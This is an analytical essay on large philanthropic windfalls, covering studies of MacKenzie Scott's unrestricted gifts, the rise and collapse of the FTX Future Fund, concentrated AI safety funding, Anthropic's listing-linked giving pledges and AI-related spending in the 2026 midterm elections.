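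Nonprofit leaders were very positive about the gifts overall. Only 2 per cent reported a major challenge with the gift and 17 per cent a minor one, almost the same as the year before, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023). The replies were confidential, but leaders who have just received $5 million are unlikely to judge the gift harshly.

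The Center has a stake too, since Scott gave it $10 million, though other donors paid for the study and the Center left itself out of the sample. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found little difference in reply rates between large or foreign groups and the rest. They could not check whether groups in trouble were less likely to reply, which matters more.

### Comparing recipients with similar groups

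Tax returns avoid some of these problems. The Center matched American recipients with nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income, and found that the recipients' spending rose by nearly 50 per cent in two years, while the other groups' rose by about 25 per cent. The recipients' reserves also covered twice as many months of spending. But the Center measured each recipient from the year of its own gift and the comparison groups from 2020 to 2023, so the two sets of figures cover somewhat different years.

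Jennifer Walsh at Harvard made a more careful comparison in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (2025), which studied 567 of Scott's gifts from 2020 to 2022, averaging $8.4 million. She matched each recipient with four nonprofits that had closely resembled it in spending, donations, grants made and number of employees over the previous four years. Recipients and their matches had followed parallel trends before the gifts, so she attributed the gap that opened afterwards to Scott's money.

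Other donors gave more after a Scott gift. Over the year of the gift and the next two, recipients took in extra donations and government grants worth 64 per cent of the gift, and spent an extra amount equal to 106 per cent of it. The new income paid for much of that spending, so the gift was not used up, which is consistent with the Center's survey. Subtracting the extra income from the extra spending shows how fast recipients were using the gift itself. The last three rows assume, as Walsh does, that the pattern of year two continues.

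| Years after the gift | Extra spending, cents per dollar of gift | Extra donations and grants | Gift left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13 | 92 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 82 |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 58 |
| 3 (projected) | 50 | 26 | 34 |
| 4 (projected) | 50 | 26 | 10 |
| 5 (projected) | 50 | 26 | none |

By the end of year two, the average group had used about 42 per cent of its gift, close to the share leaders reported to the Center. The gift runs out in the fifth year, or a little later if the group invests the unspent part well. When the money runs out, a group whose gift equalled one year's budget would be spending 50 per cent more than before the gift, and would have to cut its spending by about a sixth. If the extra donations had also faded, it would have to cut a third.

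The main evidence on the funding cliff is still to come, because Walsh projects that the gifts of 2020 to 2022 will run out between 2025 and 2027, and her data stop before then. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in 2025, for the first time, most of Scott's gifts went to groups she had funded before. Other recipients have meanwhile lost federal grants. Both changes will make it hard to isolate the effect of the first gift.

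The 64 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. Walsh matched groups on their finances but not their cause, and nearly half of the recipients in the Center's survey work on social justice. Donors were giving unusually large sums to racial justice groups in 2020 and 2021, so some of the extra donations may have been a response to the cause rather than to Scott's gifts.

*Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes* (Yonce, 2023) looked at unrestricted windfalls of all kinds and found nearly the opposite, with later donations falling and chief executives more likely to leave. Part of the drop in donations may be statistical, since an exceptionally good year is often followed by an ordinary one. The results may also differ because other donors treat a gift from Scott as a recommendation, knowing that her staff investigated the group first, whereas a bequest or the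 money from a viral appeal carries no such endorsement.

### Reserves, pay and unrestricted money

General operating support rose from 30 to 42 per cent of foundation grants between 2016 and 2022, by Walsh's count. The usual argument for it is the "nonprofit starvation cycle". Donors insist that their money go directly to programmes, so groups skimp on accountants, computers and savings, work less well, and then look like poor candidates for more money. If this cycle were holding Scott's recipients back, they should have spent a larger share on overheads and saved more once they were free to decide how to use their money.

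Walsh found no change in the overhead share, even among groups that had depended most on restricted grants. She also found no significant rise in savings relative to spending. This is weak evidence against the Center's finding about reserves, because the estimate for cash and investments is imprecise and, if anything, points towards larger savings. And Scott's staff looked for groups with stable finances, which are the least likely to have been underfunded before her gifts.

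Two years after the gift, the highest-paid person at a recipient earned about $20,900 more than at comparable groups, an increase of 9 per cent. The next four earned 13.6 per cent more and ordinary employees 5.8 per cent more. Walsh suspects that executives raised their pay partly for their own benefit, though she can't rule out that better pay kept good people. She calculates that raises for the top five people, if continued forever, would absorb 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and the donations it attracted. In any one year they cost less than 2 cents per dollar of the gift. Raises for ordinary staff, who earned about $47,000 on average, may have been overdue, but they are still a permanent cost paid for with temporary money, which is how the Sierra Club got into difficulty.

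The best case for unrestricted support comes from groups that lost other income. Village Enterprise, which helps poor people in Africa start businesses, drew on its gift after the United States cut foreign aid, according to Fortune. One leader in the Center's survey said the money had given the organisation "a fighting chance" under political attack. Groups can't use project grants this way, and they can use unrestricted money this way only if they haven't already spent it. The Ford Foundation and the Ballmer Group, the philanthropy of former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie, have run similar programmes. Studies of both found few of the problems that funders feared, although those grants had time limits.

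### Why so few groups got into trouble

Scott's gifts were sudden but had no spending deadline, so recipients never had to grow very fast. Walsh estimates that after two years they had only 2.9 per cent more employees than comparable groups, and the Center's figures of two hires and a median staff of 50 imply similar growth. GiveDirectly's staff burned out in 2020 because they had to respond quickly to the pandemic, and a surge of money aimed at an election or a vote in Congress also has to be spent quickly.

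Recipients also gave some of the money away. Before the gift, grants made up about 2 per cent of spending at groups that mainly provide services, and two years after it the share was 2.5 percentage points higher. Walsh reads this as a sign of diminishing returns, reasoning that a group gives money away when others can do more good with it. If so, the increase would be direct evidence of a limit on absorptive capacity. But her reading assumes that groups try to do the most good they can, and in 2020 to 2022 they had a simpler reason to hand out cash, because many of the people they served had lost their incomes.

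Scott's staff also vet groups for several years of results, experienced leaders and sound accounts. Most American nonprofits have budgets of $500,000 or less, while the smallest quarter of recipients in the Center's survey had budgets of up to $2.8 million. The Minnesota Freedom Fund, with its one employee, would have been an unlikely choice. The good results therefore apply to established groups that a careful donor has already picked, and they are very little evidence of how new ones would do.

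Walsh's study also could not have detected a gift that destroyed its recipient, because it included only organisations that survived through 2022. One foundation leader told the Center they had seen "many organizations killed by the large gift", but most of the others thought nonprofits could handle large gifts at least fairly well. Nobody has published a count of organisations that failed this way.

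The newest gifts are also larger. Panorama Global, a nonprofit that analyses Scott's giving each year, calculates that the average grant in 2025 was $38.5 million, more than four times the average in Walsh's sample. The results of these gifts will be harder to assess because recipients may delay disclosing the amount, and about 45 per cent of the grants in the December 2025 round had no figure attached, according to Panorama Global's *Understanding MacKenzie Scott's December 2025 Philanthropic Giving*.

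### Advocacy

Thirty per cent of the groups in the Center's last survey called themselves advocacy organisations, though they could choose more than one category and many also provide services. Twenty-seven per cent spent some of the gift on advocacy. The Center reports almost nothing separately for advocacy organisations, except that leaders of advocacy and social justice groups were slightly more worried about their finances in general.

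Most of the evidence that the gifts did good is about services, with groups reporting more patients, loans and meals. A food bank or clinic with more money can usually serve more people, but advocates may do excellent work for years without getting a law passed. Only about a fifth of the recipients tracked political or policy outcomes to judge the gift's effect, and nearly a third collected no information on its effect. Charities' lobbying limits also apply to unrestricted gifts, so advocates can't spend the money as freely as the word "unrestricted" suggests.

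Scott's method seems to lower the risk of capture, because a donor who pays everything at once and asks for no reports has little left to threaten a group with. But most of her gifts now go to earlier recipients, which gives nonprofit leaders more reason to wonder what would please her, and 46 per cent of the foundation leaders complained that her selection process was opaque. Her method seems less likely to reduce channelling, because any donor who looks for experienced leaders and stable accounts will mostly fund professional organisations. Only 11 per cent of the recipients described themselves as grassroots groups. Neither study looked at what happened to the groups she passed over.

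Walsh's method also can't detect effects on a whole movement. If a surge of money to a movement's leading groups provokes its opponents, they will attack unfunded groups too, and the comparison will show no difference. It would also miss some of the benefit if recipients passed money to groups in the comparison set. Legislators cut back New York's bail law three times, even though the campaigners behind it may all have managed their grants well.

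## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

Scott mostly gave to established organisations and paid them in full at once. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, another donor with a new fortune, set out to fund projects that in many cases did not exist yet. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange he had founded, and estimates that spring put his wealth at about $24 billion. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, often by explicit calculation, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to global health charities, while others, known as longtermists, try to prevent disasters that could ruin humanity's future, such as engineered pandemics or AI that people can't control.

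On 28 February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist work. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million in funding that year and said the fund could in principle give up to $1 billion. Its four staff were Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism.

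### Where $132 million went

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. The fund's rounded figures for its three ways of giving don't quite add up to that total.

| Who chose the recipients | Grants | $ million | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, from applications to an open call | 69 | 26 | $380,000 |
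| Outside regrantors | 168 | 31 | $185,000 |
| Staff, from projects they already knew of | 25 | 73 | $2.9 million |

The fund's stated aim for the year was to test new ways of giving, but it gave out more than half of the money in the most traditional way. Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants of its own, received $15 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports student groups, received about $14 million. Fortune (2022) noted that Beckstead and MacAskill were both advisers to Longview. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they are a good reason not to let four people control most of the new money.

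AI received 76 grants, more than any other cause, but only $20 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Preventing pandemics and other biological disasters received $30 million, and effective altruism itself received $34 million. The surge in AI safety funding therefore consisted largely of modest grants, many to individuals.

### The open call

The fund gave applicants three weeks to apply and said it would try to answer within fourteen days. More than 1,700 applied, and about 12 per cent of decisions took longer than that. On the announcement page, applicants asked when they would hear, and university offices asked for the foundation's address and legal status to process the paperwork. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the foundation was a 501(c)(3). The questions were routine, and answering them would not have exposed anything wrong at the exchange,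 but the four-person team was clearly struggling to keep up.

The fund accepted 4 per cent of the applications. Initial reviewers scored each one out of ten and gave roughly 340 of them six or more. About 61 of the 69 successful applications came from that group. The staff spent much of their time arguing over borderline cases, and the call for applications took them about twice as long as they had hoped.

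They were also disappointed by who applied. They had wanted technology founders who were sympathetic to longtermism but had never worked on it. Instead, most of the promising applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow.

Some readers of the June update thought the test had been unfair. One, writing as Locke_USA, doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. Another, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but didn't hear of the call until mid-April, after it had closed. They seem right, and the result is weak evidence of how many founders a slower search might have found. It does suggest that a large sum of money attracts requests much faster than it attracts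 people able to use it.

### Lending out the judgment

The fund used regranting because it was short of staff. The program began with 21 regrantors in February, and by April more than 100 had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. Regrantors proposed grants, and the staff checked them, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their choices were, and paid extra if it later backed a project they had started. It did not publish their names.

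Beckstead and colleagues' favourite example was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the treaty banning biological weapons. A regrantor read it and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. The scheme was meant for grants like this, but Leach's choice was the kind of career decision that is hard to undo.

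By June the staff liked regranting best of their experiments. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and they thought they would not have found most of the recipients themselves. They estimated they would have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. But the staff were assessing their own work after only four months, before most projects had produced anything. More than half the regrantors had not yet made a grant, and eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million granted.

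In replies to the update, readers argued over whether the regrantors' identities should be secret. One wanted a list of regrantors and their interests. Jeff Kaufman replied that people seeking money would overwhelm the regrantors. Ryan Carey replied that applicants could exploit a public list by approaching people until they found one willing to fund a harmful project. Another reader, Gavin, feared that regrantors would start to suspect a motive behind every friendly conversation. He conceded that secrecy also had risks, including nepotism and too little accountability, and thought the open call had helped to balance them. By then the open call had closed, and the staff had no plans to run another in the next few months.

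### The argument over spending

The Centre for Effective Altruism started in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's, paying salaries of £15,000 a year. By the spring of 2022, the movement's student groups were offering weekly restaurant dinners and free retreats, and the movement was flying students across the Atlantic to its conferences. Members began to argue on its online forum about how this spending was affecting them.

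Some worried about how it looked for a movement that had long told people a few thousand dollars could save a child's life to rent houses for students at rich universities. Others thought the damage to people's judgment was worse. Members had once been expected to give money, but a first-year student could now get a salary, travel and status by starting a longtermist group, and so had little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Some organisers who weren't convinced by it reportedly went along because that was where the money was. This resembles capture, but of individuals rather than organisations. People who depended on grants also had a reason not to criticise the few people who awarded them.

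Defenders of the spending argued that the old frugality had been wasteful too, because it used up capable people's time and put off anyone who wanted an ordinary middle-class life. One said the reluctance to spend had made him doubt whether effective altruists took their own ideas seriously. Several thought an extravagant dinner mattered much less than a badly chosen large grant. A bad grant does waste more money, but newcomers saw the dinners and not the grants.

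The bluntest warning came in April, in *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022) by the forum user CitizenTen. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of online groups that traded tips on getting grants by pretending to care about the right causes. The first commenter asked how common this was and what evidence there was, and CitizenTen admitted that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". CitizenTen also left funders few remedies by opposing both stricter grantmaking and an end to support for young people.

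Better evidence appeared in the fund's June update, where staff complained that many applications "seemed relatively shoehorned into our areas of interest". Shoehorning isn't fraud, and every funder with a theme sees it. The fund rejected 96 per cent of applicants, so any pretenders in the open call mostly failed. Regranting was probably easier to exploit, because staff checked mainly for harm and relied on one person, who might know the applicant socially, to judge the merits. Nobody in these discussions produced a case that others could check.

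It is harder to judge whether money weakened criticism. The arguments took place in public and drew hundreds of replies, and a regrantor had put $100,000 towards prizes for essays criticising effective altruism. People also said openly that the money might shrink, since a crypto company's value could collapse. But hardly anyone in these discussions asked whether FTX was sound, and grantees were badly placed to find out. According to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025), the movement was only beginning to reckon with its new wealth when FTX failed.

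### November 2022

In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them, because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted by Fortune, they wrote that it looked as though there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

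The fund lasted a little over eight months. Its staff had planned to review the quality of the regrants once the regranting trial ended that autumn, and they resigned only weeks after it did.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American law, the people managing a bankrupt company's estate can demand, on behalf of its creditors, the return of gifts the company made while it was insolvent, even if the recipients didn't know anything was wrong. A supplier can respond that it provided goods in return for its payment, but a charity has usually given the company nothing of comparable value.

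The largest recovery from the movement came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. In December 2023 they announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The British charity paid $4.3 million of this, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024), so the American one paid about $22.5 million. The estate in effect gave up its weaker legal claim to some $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

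Effective Ventures paid the settlement with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to let it use, so it could then assure new donors that their gifts would go to its projects. But the settlement came thirteen months after the collapse, and until then Effective Ventures could not honestly have given that assurance.

Small recipients did better. The estate's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that suing many of the smaller groups that had received regranted money would cost more than it was worth, according to a forum discussion of the filing in *Habryka's Quick takes*. The lawyers also thought that some of those groups might have had extra legal defences. Regranting through an organisation therefore gave the final recipients some protection, but left the intermediary to answer for money it had already given away.

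### More people competing for the old amount of money

In a 2026 forum discussion, a member of the movement recalled that the FTX Future Fund had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people left their jobs to start new groups. A few months later funding was back to its earlier level, but many more people were working in the field, so the standard for getting a grant was much higher. The writer guessed that hundreds of people might have made decisions they came to regret.

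An invented example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a field has 100 people and money for 100 salaries. The money doubles, 60 people quit other jobs to join, and then the money falls back to its old level. The field now has 160 people and money for 100 salaries, so 60 must leave, even though it has as much money as it started with. Some of those 60 may have been there before the surge.

The writer marked the numbers in the account as guesses. The fund made $20 million of AI grants in four months, a rate of $60 million a year, so it could have doubled the field's spending, which had been about that much. The estimate of hundreds of stranded people seems possible but high. By June, regrantors had made more than 30 grants for training or changing careers, and the larger grants also paid for staff. But many of the smallest grants went to students for a summer, and those students gave up little.

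Funding also shrank because Facebook's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022. Those shares were the main source of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining funder. That November, Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its standard for longtermist grants, partly because so many of the Future Fund's grantees now needed money.

Some of the people who had changed jobs had been "earning to give", as Bankman-Fried had set out to do. When they left well-paid work to start AI safety groups, they stopped donating to the field and began applying for grants. The surge made the field more dependent on its few large funders even before the largest new one collapsed.

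### What honest money would have changed

Only the fraud explains why grantees had to give back money they had already received. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), Kaufman made this point about employees at Anthropic, an AI company, arguing that even if the AI industry crashed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that donors had honestly earned. The fraud also tied effective altruism's name to a famous crime, which probably cost it supporters that a bankruptcy without fraud would not have.

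The unpaid commitments would have vanished in the same week if FTX had been an honest company that failed. The foundation had named three other major contributors, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, but they all worked for Bankman-Fried's businesses, so all four donors' money depended on the same source. Regranting did not reduce this dependence. It gave applicants more than 100 people to approach, which some in the movement took for a more diverse set of funders, but every regrantor was drawing on the same account. An honest donor can remove much of the danger by paying the whole grant at the start, as Scott does, but if the donor is fraudulent, grantees can still owe money they have already spent.

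The fund's speed made the collapse harder on grantees, though it did not cause it. They had at most eight months to hire staff, show results and find a second funder, and most had much less. If the fund had made fewer grants in its first year and kept a reserve for each, fewer people would have left their jobs before November. But Leach might have gone to the law firm, and some projects that the staff valued would not have started. A donor deciding how fast to give would have had to weigh those losses too.

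## AI safety advocacy and its new money, 2023 to 2026

When FTX failed in November 2022, few people outside the field had heard of AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. The following May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians began asking researchers in this small field for advice.

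AI safety advocates try to change laws, company practice and public opinion so that advanced AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses it to build a weapon or because people lose control of it. Much of the work is closer to research than campaigning. METR measures what new models can do and how dangerous they might be, Epoch AI tracks AI progress, and Redwood Research looks for ways to contain models that might act against their users. Other groups take findings like these to legislators. PauseAI US holds protests. It and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest groups, want governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

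The movement's first big bill, which would have made companies test their largest models for catastrophic risks, passed California's legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, got a narrower transparency law passed.

### One donor and a few dozen judges

Most of the field's charitable money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Ben Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that they supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and about 80 per cent of many groups' budgets. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, reported that Coefficient had publicly asked for more funders and admitted to holding "a concentrated share" of the money. Coefficient is also Transformer's main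 funder, as the site discloses.

This concentration has already affected the field. By January 2025, according to Todd, the couple's foundation had stopped supporting MIRI, many think tanks outside the United States and many Republican-leaning ones. Coefficient may have had good reasons in each case. But Republicans took control of the White House and Congress that month, and the cuts probably left the field with fewer allies in Washington.

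Coefficient's technical AI safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. In late November 2025 the team had three grant investigators, or about $47 million in grants for each. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, says the grants did about as much good per dollar as before, and that the team's headcount roughly tripled over the same period. If he is right, worthwhile projects had been going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them.

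That is encouraging evidence about absorptive capacity, but the people who chose the grants were judging their own choices, mostly before the projects had produced much. Part of the growth also came from a few large grants. Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, which is equal to about a quarter of the year's total. Giving out the same amount in many small grants would have taken far more work.

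Hazell has also guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy, the field's second-largest adviser to donors, had six people working on AI grants in late 2025.

### Paid staff in Washington

The first public fight over this money came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellows would draw Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, to speculative disasters, and would steer it towards licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy's ties to those companies made the arrangement look worse. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president,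 Daniela Amodei.

Horizon said it did not tell fellows what to promote. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow changed a bill. The critics' better point was that when one donor pays for many of the people who understand a new subject, legislators hear a narrower set of worries than they realise, even if every fellow is honest.

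AI safety never had many members for paid staff to replace, so its professionalisation took an unusual form. Its early advocates were researchers and philosophers, and its donors paid for more experts. Tax rules for private foundations also encouraged this. By 2026 people in the field were saying that research groups had plenty of money while lobbying groups struggled to raise any. Coefficient estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own marginal AI safety grants, because many are projects it isn't well placed to fund.

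### What Anthropic's listing released, and when

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Three sets of promises depend on those shares.

Anthropic has moved 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of its total, into a new Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund may give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

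Employees have pledged stock of their own, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give and one for each that newer staff give. About half of its 5,300 employees take part. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, which implies that longer-serving staff made roughly two-thirds of the pledges by value.

Finally, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Multiplying the share counts by different prices gives these values:

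| $ billion | At about $59, the last private price | At $83, the listing price | At $95, the price TechCrunch used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Employees' pledges | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Company match | 33 | 46 | 53 |
| Founders' pledge | 79 | 112 | 128 |

Together the promises cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop reduced the value of the shares promised to charities by about $72 billion, twelve times what the world's foundations gave to cutting carbon emissions in 2024.

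Almost none of this money is available yet. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November, until mid-May 2027, or slightly less if first-quarter results come out sooner. The founders must wait up to a year, though they may be able to sell part of their holding after about 180 days. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable.

The founders' pledge is the largest promise but also the weakest. Anthropic's share prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money. They could also fulfil the pledge and keep their voting majority. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still share in that joint vote,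 although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

The Public Benefit Fund is firmer in one sense, because it already holds the shares. But Anthropic owns the fund, and set it up as a limited-liability company rather than a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Unlike a private foundation, which must pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year, the fund has no required payout.

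Anthropic's giving already has a visible cost for shareholders. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash charge connected with its giving.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the $37 billion estimate

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds about 26 per cent of the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That looks out of date, because a funding round earlier in 2026 valued the company at about $850 billion. At that price the stake would be worth some $220 billion. The nonprofit plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than half of one per cent of $220 billion.

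Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, added up these fortunes in a widely read essay in May 2026. Ransohoff put the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that the owners would give away 10 per cent a year, or about $37 billion. If valuations doubled and donors gave faster, annual giving could approach $100 billion. Fairless doubted this forecast.

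Two people who know philanthropy well examined the estimate in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a recorded conversation from July. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thought the numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude but said the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure can show, because they depend on two volatile companies. He added that $40 billion a year is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

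Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objected mainly to the 10 per cent figure. Even rich donors in earlier waves gave 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, he said, and at that rate $370 billion yields only about $4–6 billion. He expects wealth advisers to steer Anthropic's staff into donor-advised funds, which have no required payout. Berger replied that such accounts pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich accepted roughly that average but noted that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so a few that pay out quickly could hide many that sit idle.

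Reich also suggested that the estimate may be too low, because someone who believes AI will bring abundance within ten or twenty years has little reason to save money for causes that may not need it then. Benjamin Soskis, the historian of the marriage campaign, expects a similar urgency to give, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, AsiaOne, 2026).

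The gap between $4 billion and $37 billion matters less for AI safety than for most causes because the field is so small. One per cent of the lower figure would be about $40 million, which the field could probably absorb without much trouble. One per cent of the higher figure would be $370 million, more than double Coefficient's technical grants in 2025. Berger expects increases in AI safety giving to be large by historical standards.

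The largest pools of money may also do little for advocacy. The OpenAI Foundation has hired a scientist from Coefficient to lead its work on preventing disease, and the example Anthropic gives for its fund is the labour market. The most likely source of advocacy money is Anthropic's employees, many of whom have friends in AI safety groups. But if they give mainly through donor-advised funds, as the company's arrangements encourage, the money will go to charities that can lobby only a little, and the field already has that kind of funding.

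The expected surge is already affecting behaviour. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion this year, partly because it expects other donors to start giving soon. Berger argues that funding gaps worth filling now may not exist later. Giving more now is sensible if the money comes, but some groups will face a funding cliff if it doesn't.

### The 2026 midterms

Three loose networks spent money on AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money came from people in the industry, on both sides.

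| Network | Main donors | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light rules, and one national law that overrides the states' |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; individual gifts, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards on the most powerful models |
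| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates |

The sums and aims come from Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future and Public First each ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

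Gage counted $72.3 million for all the AI committees in filings up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from the other two networks together. Another tracker, which Stan cites, put the total at $79 million.

Gage's count includes only "independent expenditures", meaning money reported to the Federal Election Commission as spent on openly urging people to vote for or against a candidate. It leaves out issue advertising, polling, salaries and public education. Public First's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, can pay for all of these. Anthropic's $40 million could not go to candidate elections, so most of it probably does not appear in the count. The totals may also rise, because committees did not have to file their post-election reports until 3 December. For Leading the Future's support of one Senate candidate in South Carolina, Gage found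 $3.2 million in the filings and $4.8 million in the press.

The biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on the safety of powerful AI models, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat gave Leading the Future no obvious ally.

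Sledge calculated that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, 42 per cent of it into the Bores race, and that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the public's dislike of AI had deterred the committees. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them.

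### Why the results say little about the money

The main reason is that Democrats did extremely well everywhere. They took control of both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists at least seven Republican Senate seats that changed hands and the Democrats' first Senate win in Kansas since 1932. According to Gage, they gained more than 40 seats in the House.

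Public First's own results follow party lines. Gage names four Democrats it backed who won (Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, and Wiener) and four Republicans who lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won. If the money had been deciding these races, party should have mattered less. Wiener also ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was going to win anyway.

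In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would expect from the national swing.

All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, since nearly all were Republicans. The one interesting case is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, because the Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, although many other factors can.

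Win rates are a poor measure in any case, because committees can pad their records with safe seats (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). In the first twelve competitive races with a result, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Cryptocurrency companies supplied most of that money, so these results are weak evidence about AI groups.

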